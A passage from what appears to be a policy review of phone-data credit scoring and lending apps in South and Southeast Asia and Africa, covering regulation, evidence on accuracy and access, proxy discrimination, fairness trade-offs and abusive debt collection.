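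That entitlement is difficult for borrowers to use. The committee's principle on explainability, "Understandable by Design", requires firms deploying AI to understand its outcomes but does not mention borrowers. The committee also said that consumers must have effective ways to complain about AI decisions, and it recommended that lenders offer accessible recourse. But that recommendation does not explicitly require lenders to give refused applicants reasons, which they may need to make a useful complaint. The RBI's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) defines explainability as a model's ability to express the important factors behind its results understandably, but does not specify who must be able to understand them.

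One RBI survey of 612 banks, finance companies and other supervised firms in early 2025 gives some idea of what firms had done voluntarily. Of the 127 that used or were developing AI, 15% used tools such as SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values. Only 18% kept audit logs and 14% did regular audits. Some of these firms used AI only for tasks such as customer support, so the figures do not measure how lenders explain credit decisions. Supporters of principles can argue that firms need time and help to build these skills, while critics can argue that most firms will not build them until they are required to.

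### Inspection and enforceable rights

A duty to give reasons may achieve little on its own, as Vietnam shows. *Algorithmic Credit Scoring in Vietnam* (Lainez and Gardner, 2023) draws on a review of the country's laws and interviews with 22 bankers and finance specialists. Vietnamese lenders already had to tell rejected applicants why, but credit law gave applicants no right to correct their credit data, appeal, ask how the lender reached its decision or get advice on improving their score. If a lender confused the food-stall owner with someone who had three other loans, she might learn of the mistake and still be unable to make the lender reconsider.

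Lainez and Gardner proposed a decree that would give borrowers these rights. It would also let outside auditors and a public body, such as the State Bank of Vietnam, inspect scoring systems, and it would bar lenders from using sensitive characteristics such as race, religion or sex. They also wanted ethical guidelines, which they hoped would later inspire enforceable rules. They did not oppose the technology. In an earlier paper, *The Prospects and Dangers of Algorithmic Credit Scoring in Vietnam* (2021), Lainez argued that regulation was vital if scoring was to deliver its benefits fairly.

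Borrowers' rights and inspections help find different problems. A borrower can spot a false entry in her own record, but she cannot tell from one refusal whether a model treats women worse than men. Suppose a lender refuses 60% of women and 45% of men who have similar incomes and repayment records. Each woman sees only her own result, while an inspector with the lender's full file can compare the groups. Removing sex from the model's inputs might not close the gap, because other data can act as a proxy for it. Lainez and Gardner gave postcodes and phone-use patterns as examples.

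Lainez and Gardner drew partly on American experience. US law lets consumers see and dispute their credit data, but the two doubted that people could use this right effectively when models have thousands of variables, especially if the method is a trade secret. They cited two American proposals that would shift work away from the consumer. Citron and Pasquale wanted the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, to have access to scoring firms' data, source code and notes on variables. Hurley and Adebayo drafted a bill that would require scoring firms to show that their models do not discriminate.

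Lenders can object that openness would reveal trade secrets and help people game the model. Gaming is a real concern, because the food-stall owner could delete her loan apps if she learned that they counted against her. But these objections are much weaker against inspection, since an official can examine a model without publishing it. A bigger problem is that regulators may be unable to inspect models well. Lainez and Gardner themselves described enforcement in emerging countries as weak, and a right to inspect a model achieves little if nobody at the regulator can interpret it.

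In Indonesia, Adam and colleagues, who work for the national research agency and the finance ministry, call for inspection. They want OJK to enforce and expand its 2024 regulation on alternative credit scoring. They also want mandatory algorithm audits to reduce bias and make scoring less opaque.

The RBI committee's description of a good audit gives an idea of what this could involve:

- The auditor checks that the input data are accurate, unbiased and lawfully collected.
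- The auditor checks that the model's design and decision logic fit its purpose and resist manipulation.
- The auditor checks that individual decisions, such as loan approvals, are explainable, fair and consistent.

The two sides agree on much of what an auditor should examine, but they disagree about how much discretion lenders should have. The RBI committee would have lenders scale their audits to a risk classification that their own boards approve, whereas Adam and colleagues would make audits compulsory.

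*How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (Ramesh, Wang and colleagues, 2022) focuses on borrowers, for whom Adam and colleagues did not hold a discussion group. It draws on interviews with 29 people on low and middle incomes in India who had used instant loan apps. Most were from Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, and all had lost significant income during the pandemic.

Many of these borrowers felt grateful to the apps. Banks had demanded documents they did not have, local moneylenders had harassed them, and relatives had embarrassed them when they asked for help. The apps lent them money within minutes and kept the matter private. In return, borrowers felt they owed the lender the data and fees it asked for. One woman compared giving access to her data with pledging gold for a loan. Another, confident she deserved credit, assumed that an unexplained refusal was due to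 her own typing mistake.

These attitudes matter because accountability usually takes three steps. A firm explains what it did, the people affected judge the explanation, and they seek consequences if they find it unacceptable. Ramesh and colleagues argued that the process can stop after the explanation, because borrowers who feel indebted do not think they have the right to object. Even if a lender told the woman who blamed her typing exactly why it refused her, she might still conclude that the fault was hers.

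This finding weakens the case for individual rights as well as for principles. Lainez and Gardner's right of appeal depends on borrowers being willing to use it. Ramesh and colleagues warned against relying on purely technical remedies, including audits and explainability. They proposed helping borrowers act together, through toolkits for consumer advocates and anonymous online spaces where people could compare experiences. Their proposal drew partly on Turkopticon, a system designed to give online pieceworkers more power over the people who hire them.

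The interviews show how some borrowers thought, but not how common these attitudes are, because the sample was 29 people recruited through an agency and personal referrals. The researchers also did not test whether a clear explanation or a simple way to appeal would have changed anyone's behaviour.

### Bans on data, collection practices and prices

The argument for bans is that a practice can be well explained and still be unacceptable. A lender could truthfully tell an applicant that it scored her on her friends' behaviour, and she might still have good reason to object. Aggarwal, whose work on UK credit regulation Lainez and Gardner discuss, argues that informed consent does not protect consumers well enough. Aggarwal proposes banning the collection and processing of some personal data, including data on relationships, health and social media use, because such data are intrinsic to a person's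 identity and autonomy.

The World Bank and the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor, which promotes financial inclusion, have called for "data minimisation", under which a lender may collect only what it strictly needs to assess creditworthiness. This could restrict lenders much less than Aggarwal's ban. Lainez and Gardner quote Douglas Merrill, who ran the American scoring firm ZestFinance, as saying "all data is credit data". A lender that takes this view could claim to need anything that improves its predictions. Aggarwal's ban would apply even if information about an applicant's friends predicted default very well.

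Lainez and Gardner point out that both proposals leave open which data to ban. They also note that ideas of privacy differ between societies, citing a study that found Vietnamese people worried about criminals getting their data, but much less about companies or the government having it. A ban could also remove information that helps some applicants. If a lender could not use a long-held SIM card as evidence of stability, the food-stall owner would lose the only feature in her favour.

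Data bans can also protect approved borrowers, who are the ones collectors shame. One borrower told Ramesh and colleagues that a lender had sent his photo and loan details to his friends and family, and that he then lost friends and his job. Even a complete explanation of why the lender approved him would not have prevented this, but a ban on copying his contacts or an effective ban on messaging them might have.

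A similar argument applies to prices. The borrowers in the Indian study described platforms deducting fees of 20–25% before paying out the loan. With a 20% fee, someone who borrows 10,000 rupees receives 8,000 but owes 10,000, which is a charge of 25% on the money received, before any interest. One borrower considered late-payment charges perfectly fine, given the app's advantages. If people in urgent need accept almost any price, explaining the price will not lower it, whereas a cap might. The cap would have to cover fees as well as interest, or lenders could move the cost from one to the other.

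The strongest objection to these bans is that some people would lose access to loans. In the earlier worked example, the average applicant no longer qualified for a loan once the fee was capped at 9. If a ban on abusive collection also raised the lender's loss on each default from 70 to 80, the cut-off would fall further, from 11.4% to 9 / (9 + 80), or 10.1%. Supporters of bans can reply that a loan is not worth preserving if it is profitable only because the lender can threaten the borrower's family. They would still need to show that the people who lost access would not turn to something worse, such as an unlicensed app.

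### Where the views part

How much harm strict rules would do depends on whether phone data widens access to credit. The RBI committee argues for lighter checks on the assumption that alternative data helps lenders find people who would repay but whom banks overlook. If that assumption is right, strict rules or a ban on useful data could shut out many good borrowers. Either measure would do less harm if lenders mainly use the data to choose among people who could already borrow, or to lend to people who cannot afford the loans.

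The views also differ on where the harm comes from. Inspecting models makes most sense if people suffer mainly from wrongful refusals and biased scores. If most of the harm comes from collectors and fees, even an audit of every scoring model could miss it. The two sources of harm may be linked, because a lender can use the same phone permission to score an applicant and later to pressure her.

Views also differ on who can use an explanation. Malhotra's entitlement to know why is valuable if a borrower can correct an error, change something that affects the decision or go to another lender. The interviews by Ramesh and colleagues give reasons to doubt that borrowers will do any of these. If the explanation is written for supervisors, an inspector might find a problem in the model file that no borrower could have found, or might file it without acting on it.

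Each approach requires regulators to detect different things. To enforce principles or audits, they need access to models and staff who understand them. A ban on reading contacts is easier to check, but officials may never see a threat that a collector sends from a private number.

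## Whether phone data widens access to credit fairly

The assumption that phone data widens access to credit combines three claims: that scores rank applicants well by risk, that lenders approve more people because of the scores, and that those people are better off with a loan. Evidence for one claim may not support the others. A lender could use an accurate model to refuse more applicants, and a lender that approved everyone would widen access without helping people who cannot repay.

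### How well phone data predicts default

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from three early studies that compared new kinds of data with credit bureau scores. Björkegren and Grissen used call and text records from a South American telephone company. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2018) covers 270,399 purchases from a German online furniture shop that shipped goods before customers paid. It uses ten traces that customers leave on a website, such as device type, the time of day and whether the email address contains the customer's name. Agarwal and colleagues used data on about 417,000 applications to the Indian lender CASHe, which approved about 272,000 of them.

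The table shows the AUC, the measure of ranking accuracy on which coin-flipping scores 0.5.

| People studied | Credit bureau data only | Phone or web data only | Phone or web data, for people without a bureau score or file |
|---|---|---|---|
| South American phone customers | 0.51–0.57 | 0.61–0.76 | 0.63–0.77 |
| German online shoppers | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Indian app borrowers | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

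Phone data had the clearest advantage in South America, where bureau files were thin and only 16% of customers had three or more firms reporting on them. If the company had accepted only the safer half of customers with bureau files, 9.7% of those accepted would have defaulted under the bureau's ranking and 8.3% under the phone ranking. Customers without a file whose phone scores were as good as the safer half's defaulted less often, at 6.6%.

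The German bureau used richer records, and the web traces did only slightly better than its score. But the two contained different information, so a model combining them reached 0.74.

In India, adding call logs to the other phone data raised the AUC to 0.66. Defaulters tended to concentrate their calls on fewer people and seemed less likely to respond when others called. In a test on borrowers whose data had not been used to train the model, call-log features reached an AUC of 0.74, against 0.59 for detailed data on income and spending. However, India now prohibits lending apps from reading contact lists and call logs, as noted in *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026), a report for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in private companies for the World Bank Group. The best Indian results therefore depend on data that lenders are no longer allowed to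 collect, and without call logs the phone data performed only slightly better than the credit score.

All three datasets end by 2018, and newer research on the three countries contains little about accuracy. Adam and colleagues found no reliable figures on how many Indonesian financial institutions use alternative scoring or how many small businesses benefit. *Innovative credit scoring* (2025), a memo on Indonesia from the poverty research network J-PAL, calls for more research on how these scores affect lending decisions.

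### Whether more people get loans

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how many of CASHe's refused applicants could have received a loan. They assumed the lender would approve anyone whose predicted chance of default was below 10%, compared with an actual default rate of 12% among its borrowers. About 42% of the refused applicants would have qualified, or roughly 61,000 applications. Nobody observed whether these people would have repaid, so the estimate depends on the model's accuracy. The applicants also differed from the food-stall owner in the earlier example, because CASHe required bank statements and a salary slip; only a fifth of its borrowers lacked a credit score.

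Lenders do not always use new kinds of data to reach people without a credit history. *Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning*, a study of a large Mexican lender, found that data from a delivery app predicted repayment among such people, but it also reports that fintech lenders mainly serve people who already have a credit history.

*The Rise and Regulation of Digital Credit* (Alibhai, Breza and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 139,000 Indonesian credit records from a private bureau. By the end of the period covered, over 40% of borrowers had at least one loan from a digital lender. These lenders had reached many people who previously had no bank, though they mostly financed consumption and had limited geographical reach. Java has about 56% of Indonesia's population but almost 80% of borrower accounts, according to KrASIA's *Millions of Indonesians fall into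 digital debt trap as spending power wanes*.

Digital lenders widened access to credit, but borrowers whose first loan came from one had default rates 5 to 7 percentage points higher than those who started elsewhere. A substantial share later switched to cheaper conventional credit, which counts against the fear that most stay trapped in expensive loans. Those who switched were still riskier borrowers afterward. The comparison does not show that app loans cause default, because people who start with an app may already have less stable incomes.

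It also does not isolate the effect of phone data. A lender that charges high interest can tolerate more defaults, so it could reach new borrowers even if its scoring were mediocre. Indonesia's interest caps suggest that price matters a great deal. Once the caps limited what lenders could charge for risk, lenders shifted new lending towards safer existing customers and sharply cut lending to new ones, according to Alibhai and colleagues. This response is what one would expect from the earlier worked example, in which a lower fee excluded the average applicant. The researchers thought the caps had weakened financial inclusion, but that reducing unsecured loans to new borrowers in big cities may have been prudent.

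Evidence from the Philippines is more limited. The national credit registry added 14 million first-time borrowers, which shows that access grew quickly, but not how many of them got loans because of phone-data scoring.

### Whether borrowers end up better off

Simply comparing borrowers with people who did not borrow is misleading, because lenders choose applicants with better prospects. Researchers can avoid this problem if a lender approves some applicants at random.

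*Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) reports the first randomised trial of the welfare effects of digital loans, run with a Nigerian lender that scores people from smartphone data. The lender applied its usual cut-off to half of the 46,937 applicants in the trial and approved the rest regardless of their score, unless it suspected fraud. The maximum first loan ranged from about 3 to 35 dollars, and interest was 15–22% a month.

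After about three months, the researchers surveyed 1,618 applicants by phone. Automatic approval had raised subjective well-being by 0.281 standard deviations, mostly by reducing depression. This is a large effect, even compared with that of cash transfers. But the researchers found no significant change in income, spending, resilience to shocks or women's economic empowerment, and could rule out large gains or losses.

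The trial has important limits. The analysis covered only about 3% of the applicants, and people struggling with their loans may have been less willing to answer a survey invitation. The lender also charged no late fees, unlike many others. Even so, 23% of the borrowers surveyed defaulted at least once.

There was also some evidence, though only suggestive, that unemployed people and those with low credit scores gained most. This points to a problem with judging access by a score's accuracy alone. A score predicts who will repay, but the people it ranks lowest may be among those who would benefit most.

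*Digital Lending and Financial Well-Being* (Chen, Even-Tov and colleagues, 2024) found larger gains in Kenya. A lender that The Star (2025) identifies as Tala had randomly approved some applicants whom its score would have rejected. Compared with similar applicants who got no loan, these borrowers' monthly income rose by 20.8% and they became 23.5% more likely to have work.

This evidence is weaker than the random approval suggests. The researchers could measure income only when someone applied again, and people whose first loan went badly may be less likely to return. They found similar effects when they checked data the app collected automatically, but this check covered only the transactions and travel of people who had kept the app.

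Other researchers compare people just above and just below a lender's cut-off, who should be very similar. One such study in Kenya, summarised in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, found that 34% of eligible people took up the loans. Access made people about 6 percentage points less likely to go without essentials after losing income. *Is Digital Credit Filling a Hole or Digging a Hole?*, a study in Malawi, found that access to loans did not reduce financial well-being, although most borrowers repaid late and incurred high fees.

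All of these studies took place in Africa, and there appears to be no comparable trial of lending apps in Indonesia, the Philippines or India. The African results suggest that small digital loans do not generally ruin people. But an average can hide severe harm to a few borrowers, and results from a lender that charges no late fees may not apply to one whose collectors message a borrower's family.

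### How phone data can stand in for sex, caste or region

Other features can act as proxies for sex even when a model excludes it, a problem that *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026) calls "proxy leakage".

The number of contacts on a phone is one possible proxy for gender. Tarunima Prabhakar, a researcher at Carnegie India, told the journalist Chandran that a model using it would probably find men more creditworthy, because Indian men have greater social mobility. CASHe's records support part of this argument. Applicants with more contacts were more likely to get a loan, even after Agarwal and colleagues accounted for earnings, education and credit scores. Completing the argument would require evidence that the women who applied had fewer contacts.

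Someone without a phone cannot apply, and Smith (2025) points out in *The Gendered Algorithm* that women in poorer countries are more likely to lack one. Singhal and ElShazly warn that models may also misclassify women who rely on shared phones. If a food-stall owner shares her phone with a husband who bets on football, the model may attribute his bets to her. Singhal and ElShazly report that the Zambian lender Eshandi treats frequent betting as a sign of higher risk.

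Location can reveal religion or caste where members of one community live close together. If past borrowers from a neighbourhood often defaulted, a model may lower the score of everyone who lives there, including people who have always repaid. Surnames in a contact list can also suggest caste, and a prayer app can suggest religion. It is very hard to find published tests of whether Indian lending apps disadvantage people by caste or religion, so the size of this problem is unknown.

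Accuracy can also vary by region. An Indonesian lender with most of its customers in Java has fewer repayment records from other islands, so its estimates for people there may be less reliable.

Even the type of phone borrowers use can indicate how wealthy they are. In the German data, the difference in default rates between iPhone and Android users was as large as that between customers with a median credit score and those at the 80th percentile. Berg and colleagues cite research showing that owning an Apple device is one of the best predictors of a high income. A scoring model that favours iPhone users may therefore partly reward wealth, which is a poor way to identify reliable borrowers among people with low incomes.

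A feature that is correlated with sex can still be fair. The number of contacts, for example, might predict repayment equally well for women and men. A lender can check by fitting its model to each group separately. If the number of contacts predicts repayment only among men, a single model for everyone may unfairly refuse women who have few contacts.

### Equal approval rates and equal error rates

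Fairness between groups can mean equal approval rates, where a lender approves the same share of applicants in each group. It can also mean equal error rates, where in each group the lender refuses the same share of the people who would have repaid and approves the same share of the people who would default.

The invented example below compares 100 applicants from a city, 80 of whom would repay, with 100 from villages, 60 of whom would repay.

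| | City | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| **Score A** | | |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 60 of 80 | 45 of 60 |
| Approved applicants who would default | 5 of 20 | 10 of 40 |
| Approval rate | 65% | 55% |
| Wrongly refused, as a share of those who would repay | 25% | 25% |
| Wrongly approved, as a share of those who would default | 25% | 25% |
| **Score B** | | |
| Approved applicants who would repay | 56 of 80 | 48 of 60 |
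| Approved applicants who would default | 4 of 20 | 12 of 40 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 60% |
| Wrongly refused, as a share of those who would repay | 30% | 20% |
| Wrongly approved, as a share of those who would default | 20% | 30% |

Score A has equal error rates but unequal approval rates, and Score B has the reverse. The conflict follows from how the approval rate is made up. If r is the share of a group that would repay, a the share of repayers whom the lender approves and b the share of defaulters whom it approves, then:

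approval rate = r × a + (1 − r) × b

With equal error rates, a and b are the same for both groups, so the gap in approval rates is:

gap = (r in the city − r in the villages) × (a − b)

For Score A, the gap is (0.8 − 0.6) × (0.75 − 0.25), or 10 percentage points. It disappears only if both groups would repay equally often or if a equals b. If a equals b, the score is useless because it approves defaulters and repayers at the same rate.

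The mathematics does not determine which kind of equality matters more. Score B gives villagers the same access as city residents but approves two more villagers than Score A who will default and then have to deal with collectors. Score A gives people who would repay the same chance of a loan wherever they live. But if villagers default more often because earlier lenders charged them more, Score A prolongs that disadvantage.

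Approval rates are much easier for an inspector to check than wrongful refusals. Calculating them requires only a list of applications, the decisions and each applicant's group. Counting wrongful refusals requires repayment records for applicants who scored below the cut-off, which lenders rarely have unless they approve some of those applicants at random, as in Nigeria and Kenya.

### Evidence on how lenders treat women

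A manager at the credit bureau TransUnion CIBIL told Chandran several years ago that women made up about 28% of retail borrowers in India and had slightly higher average credit scores than men. These figures cover borrowing in general, so they do not show how lending apps treat women who apply.

Smith interviewed 25 managers, data scientists and investors at companies with lending apps in low- and middle-income countries. They reported that fewer women than men got loans and that women received smaller amounts, despite being better at repaying. Developers typically took a "gender blind" approach because they believed machine learning was objective. Companies knew of several reasons for the gap but did not consider them their responsibility. The interviews are good evidence of how people at these companies think, but weaker evidence of the size of the gap, since most of the more than 160 people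 Smith invited did not take part.

If women repay better than men, lenders may be holding them to a stricter standard. But women may also be taking smaller loans, which are easier to repay. Their average could also be better because many of them are far safer than the cut-off requires, even if the lender applies the same cut-off to everyone. A more informative test would compare women and men who only just qualified. If the women in that group default less often, the lender could probably approve more women without taking on more risk than it already accepts from men.

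Some lenders appear to serve women well. Singhal and ElShazly analysed over a million applications to Eshandi and found that women scored slightly higher than men and received repeat loans more often. In India, Kaleidofin has facilitated more than seven million loans, mostly to women, and tests its models' accuracy by gender, income and geography. But it targets low-income women, so its record is weak evidence about ordinary lending apps. Only 12% of the 448 scoring firms that Singhal and ElShazly mapped mentioned women in their public information. One firm said in an interview that it had "not yet performed a formal gender fairness audit".

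Phone data could also correct an existing disadvantage. Lee and Yang (2024) argue that traditional credit scores are less precise for women because women often have thinner credit histories. When a lender knows little about a group, its model tends to give everyone in it a similar estimate. Very reliable women then look average, and a lender with a strict cut-off may refuse them. Alternative data could help the lender distinguish these women from less reliable borrowers.

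Scores can also be systematically wrong for a group. In research on subprime borrowing summarised by Gies College of Business (2025), Liu and Liang found that credit scores were biased against women. Phone data would not necessarily remove such a bias, so a lender would still need to compare predicted and actual defaults separately for women and men.

All of these checks require lenders to record applicants' sex, which many leave out of their models because they worry about fairness or are cautious about regulation. Singhal and ElShazly want lenders to report applications, approvals, loan sizes and repayments by sex. Lenders could do this under Lainez and Gardner's proposed ban on scoring people by sensitive characteristics, as long as they kept the information for audits and out of the model. But the ban would also rule out separate models for women and men, even if such models identified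 more women who could repay.

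## Whether the harm comes from the score or from debt collection

Unfair scoring mainly hurts people whom lenders refuse or charge too much, while abusive collection hurts approved borrowers who pay late. To judge which does more harm, a regulator needs to know how the abuse works and how well complaints reflect each kind of harm.

### From permission to threat

Suppose a lender approves the food-stall owner from the earlier examples. An abusive version of her loan would go like this:

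1. The app asks for access to her contacts, call log, text messages and stored photos, either when she first opens it or after she registers.
2. It copies some of these data to the lender's servers.
3. The lender approves a loan of 100 but deducts a fee of 20 and pays out 80.
4. It demands the full 100 back within a week.
5. When she pays late, collectors call and message her, then her relatives, friends or employer.

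Lending apps can take data from a person's phone even if she decides not to borrow. *The Cost of Convenience* (Akanji, Egele and Stringhini, 2026) examined 435 Android lending apps from five countries, including Indonesia and the Philippines, and found 37 that sent sensitive data from the phone as soon as a user opened them, before registration.

The short term makes the fee far more damaging. If the food-stall owner cannot find 100 after a week, she might borrow from a second app with the same terms. Because the fee takes a fifth of each loan, she would need to borrow 125 to repay the first loan, about 156 to repay the second and about 195 to repay the third. After four weeks, she would owe 195 and have had only 80 to spend. With a single four-week loan at the same fee, she would owe 100. One Indian borrower told Ramesh and colleagues about a similar cycle. She borrowed from friends to repay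 an app and from another app to repay the friends, and at one point had loans from four apps.

Collectors also need to know which contacts to call. Ramesh and colleagues report that lenders analysed contact lists to identify the people closest to a borrower, and sometimes picked the wrong people. An entry saved as "Mum" or "Boss" would be an obvious target. Some lenders analysed contacts over debts as small as 2,000 rupees, or about 27 dollars.

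### How one permission serves two purposes

Several kinds of phone data are useful for both scoring and collection.

| Data on the phone | Possible use in scoring | Possible use in collection |
|---|---|---|
| Contact list | Number of contacts | Names and numbers of relatives and colleagues |
| Call log | Share of calls missed, number of people called | Whom the borrower speaks to most |
| Location | Past defaults in the area | Where to find the borrower |
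| Stored photos | Copies of payslips or identity documents | Pictures to send to people the borrower knows |

An app with permission to read a contact list can read every entry, even if its scoring model uses only the number of entries. A lender that cannot read the list can use the call log instead. Akanji and colleagues point out that the call log gives collectors more current information about whom the borrower speaks to than the contact list does.

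According to Akanji and colleagues, many privacy policies describe this data collection as "creditworthiness assessment", so a borrower cannot tell from the wording how the lender will use her data. A lender could separate scoring from debt collection by having the app count the contacts on the phone and send only the total. This would not weaken the model, and collectors would never receive the names, so a lender that copies the full list needs a justification other than scoring.

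### Contact lists as collateral

Collateral motivates repayment because the borrower loses something valuable if she defaults. A lender's access to her contact list can have the same effect by putting her reputation at risk.

The best evidence comes from China. *Digital Footprints as Collateral for Debt Collection* (Dai, Han and colleagues, 2020) studied 41,711 overdue loans from an online lender that called both borrowers and the people they phoned most. The study matched 14,768 borrowers whose frequent contacts the lender knew with the same number whose contacts it did not know. After the first round of calls, the daily chance of repayment rose by 1.8 percentage points more among borrowers with known contacts, a relative increase of 16.6% over an average of about 11%.

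Borrowers with known contacts were more likely to fall behind. Yet the lender was more likely to approve them, even after the researchers accounted for credit scores, account balances and past loan applications. This suggests that the lender valued contacts as a way to collect debts, not just as a sign of reliability. The two groups may still have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

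*Angry Borrowers* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found what looks like the opposite result at another Chinese lender. The lender first warned late borrowers that it would notify people they knew, and on the fourth day its agents began calling those people. The agents had time for only about 75% of overdue loans, so the researchers compared loans that agents got to late in the day with similar loans that agents never got to. The calls raised the default rate by 5.9 to 14.3 percentage points. The researchers think angry borrowers retaliated by refusing to pay.

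These findings are compatible if the threat of exposure works better than exposure itself. Liao and colleagues cite earlier research in which the threat reduced default. They also found that the backlash was concentrated in the months before August 2016, when few borrowers expected such calls, and was insignificant afterwards. Dai and colleagues' data begin in July 2017, when the practice was well known.

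A threat that works can change who gets a loan. In the earlier example, a lender with a fee of 9 broke even at an 11.4% chance of default. It would refuse an applicant with a 13% chance. If the threat of calls to her family lowered that to 11%, the lender could profitably approve her without learning anything new about whether she can afford the loan.

Dai and colleagues see a benefit in letting borrowers pledge their contacts, because it could extend credit to people who have nothing else to pledge. They argue that a lender can contact a borrower's acquaintances lawfully and without abuse. But pledging contacts, unlike pledging gold, exposes people who never agreed to the loan.

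### Documented cases

The Philippines has the most detailed official record. *Press Statement of Privacy Commissioner Raymund E. Liboro* reports that in 2019, investigators at the privacy regulator, the NPC, examined three lending apps and found evidence of unauthorised disclosure of personal data, some of it malicious. The apps could access phone directories, cameras, locations and storage.

Later cases involved licensed companies. Between September 2022 and March 2023, the SEC received 251 complaints about Link Credit, which ran the apps iPeso and PesoIn, according to *SEC sanctions more erring lending firms*. The company threatened borrowers and contacted their colleagues and emergency contacts, Newsbytes.PH reports. Another licensed firm, Convenience Cash Lending, sent borrowers threatening messages and funeral services.

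In February 2025, authorities raided an office in Makati City that they suspected of making threats for several lending apps. Some of the debtors had suffered depression because of the harassment, according to GMA News' *SEC* (2025). Lenders can also pressure people without using phone data. *SEC fines lender over abusive debt collection* (Romero, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the SEC fined HC Consumer Finance for trying to collect a debt at the home of people who had not guaranteed it. The lender had continued after the borrower objected in writing.

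In Indonesia, *Ramai Perundungan Konsumen Kredit*, an article on the national ombudsman's website (Ombudsman RI), describes an illegal online lender that spread personal data, bullied borrowers and took money from a borrower's savings account. In June 2026 OJK summoned the company behind the online lending platform Solusiku over alleged breaches in debt collection, according to *Pinjol Solusiku Diduga Langgar Proses Penagihan, OJK Turun Tangan* (Akhir, 2026).

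A borrower in India told Ramesh and colleagues that he lost friends and his job after a lender exposed his debt, and that he had attempted suicide. The researchers blame predatory loan platforms for many borrowers' suicides, but they cite an outside source for this, not their interviews. Akanji and colleagues also cite reports linking lending-app abuse to suicides in India, Pakistan and the Philippines. Neither group investigated individual deaths. Harassment may have been one of several causes, alongside the debt itself, lost income or illness.

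### What people complain about

Official complaint counts measure different things, so they cannot be added together. For the Philippines, the SEC figures below come from Magno (2025), *SEC plans unified lending ID to improve credit access, stop lending abuses*, the NPC figure comes from Liboro's statement, and the Presidential Anti-Organized Crime Commission total comes from *PAOCC gets over 47,400 complaints vs online lending apps* (2026). For Indonesia, VOI's *OJK* (2025) covers complaints about debt collectors, and Saputra (2026), *OJK Terima 70.523 Pengaduan Lewat APPK per Agustus 2026*, covers the more recent totals.

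| Body and period | Complaints | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, January to mid-September 2025 | 5,415 about lending and financing companies | 66% about unfair debt collection |
| NPC, 2019 | 921 about online lenders | Misuse of contacts, disclosure, threats and intrusive data use |
| Anti-Organized Crime Commission, August 2024 to January 2026 | 47,446 about lending apps | Allegedly abusive behaviour |
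| OJK, January 2024 to January 2025 | 13,540 about debt collectors | 59% about online lenders |
| OJK, January to mid-August 2026 | 70,523 about financial firms | 44% about fintech firms |
| OJK, January to August 2026 | 30,328 about illegal firms | 88% about illegal online loans |

Only the SEC figure shows how common harassment is among complaints of all kinds. The other 34%, or 1,845 complaints, could concern prices, refusals or something else. Some borrowers do complain about price. The SEC's Davao office had received about 85 complaints by November 2025, mainly about high interest and harassment, including death threats, according to SunStar's *Over 80 harassment complaints from online lending victims logged*.

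In India, the founder of the consumer group JivanamAsteya told Chandran that most grievances concerned unauthorised platforms that misused data or harassed borrowers. Others concerned high interest or refusals without explanation, but he gave no percentages.

The totals are also inexact. An industry association once referred about 20,000 complaints to the SEC, but many of them were repeats. Indonesian counts of closed lenders conflict too. ANTARA's *OJK shuts down 953 illegal online lenders in Q1 2026* (2026) gives 953 for three months, while *Pinjol Ilegal Terus Dibabat, 951 Entitas Dihentikan hingga Agustus 2026* (Saputra, 2026) gives 951 for eight.

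### Licensed and unlicensed lenders

SEC commissioner Rogelio Quevedo blamed the harassment on unregistered platforms. He told senators that 3,315 of the 3,570 collection complaints were against them. But Magno reports that he counted another 435 against unregistered firms or platforms, and the two counts add up to 3,750, which is more than the total he gave. His figures therefore don't establish how much of the harassment comes from unlicensed lenders, and the SEC's own cases show that licensed lenders harassed borrowers too.

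The apps' permissions do not clearly separate the two groups either. Akanji and colleagues found that 27 of the approved Philippine apps, about half, requested access to contacts or accounts that national rules prohibit. Only 3 of 11 apps that the regulator had removed from its list did so. The sample of removed apps is small, and these apps differ from those that never had a licence. Requesting a permission also does not prove that the lender misused it.

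In Indonesia, only 4 of 52 approved apps requested the contact list, while 21 requested the phone's precise location. Yet OJK received 7,993 complaints about online lenders' collectors in 13 months. The complaints are probably about licensed platforms, because OJK listed online lenders beside banks and finance companies and counts illegal lenders separately. If so, many collectors are causing distress without a copied contact list. They can call the borrower or the emergency contacts on the application form.

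Complaints about illegal online loans are more frequent, at about 3,300 a month in 2026. That figure covers every kind of problem, and nobody knows how many loans illegal lenders make, so it cannot show how much riskier each loan is.

### Why scoring harm stays out of sight

Harassment probably dominates the complaints partly because people notice it. A borrower knows when a collector has called her mother. An applicant whom a biased model refuses sees only the refusal, and a borrower who pays too much cannot see what the lender charged someone with the same risk. The number of complaints depends on all three terms in this product:

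complaints = people harmed × share who recognise the harm × share of those who complain

The numbers below are invented.

| | Harassed borrowers | Wrongly refused applicants |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Share who recognise the harm | 100% | 2% |
| Share of those who complain | 20% | 10% |
| Complaints | 200 | 20 |

Harassment accounts for 91% of the complaints in this example but only 9% of the people harmed.

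The Indian interviews suggest that many people would not recognise unfair scoring. One borrower praised a loan app because it "does not see caste or religion or skin color", although he had no way to check. One woman suspected that lenders offered women less money but did not regard this as discrimination. She borrowed through her husband's phone and advised a friend to do the same. When an app refused people without explanation, they often felt ashamed, which made them less likely to seek help.

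Complaint categories can also obscure the role of credit scoring in harassment. If a model approves someone who cannot afford the loan and a collector later threatens her, the regulator records a complaint about collection. Better scoring might have prevented the threats, as might a lender that did not rely on pressuring borrowers to make risky loans profitable.

None of this shows that hidden scoring harm is large. Losing a job after a lender exposes a debt is usually far worse than missing a loan of 100, so harassment could do more damage than scoring even if it affects fewer people. But a wrongful refusal also does harm, since automatic approval improved applicants' well-being in the Nigerian trial.

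### Data that would settle the question

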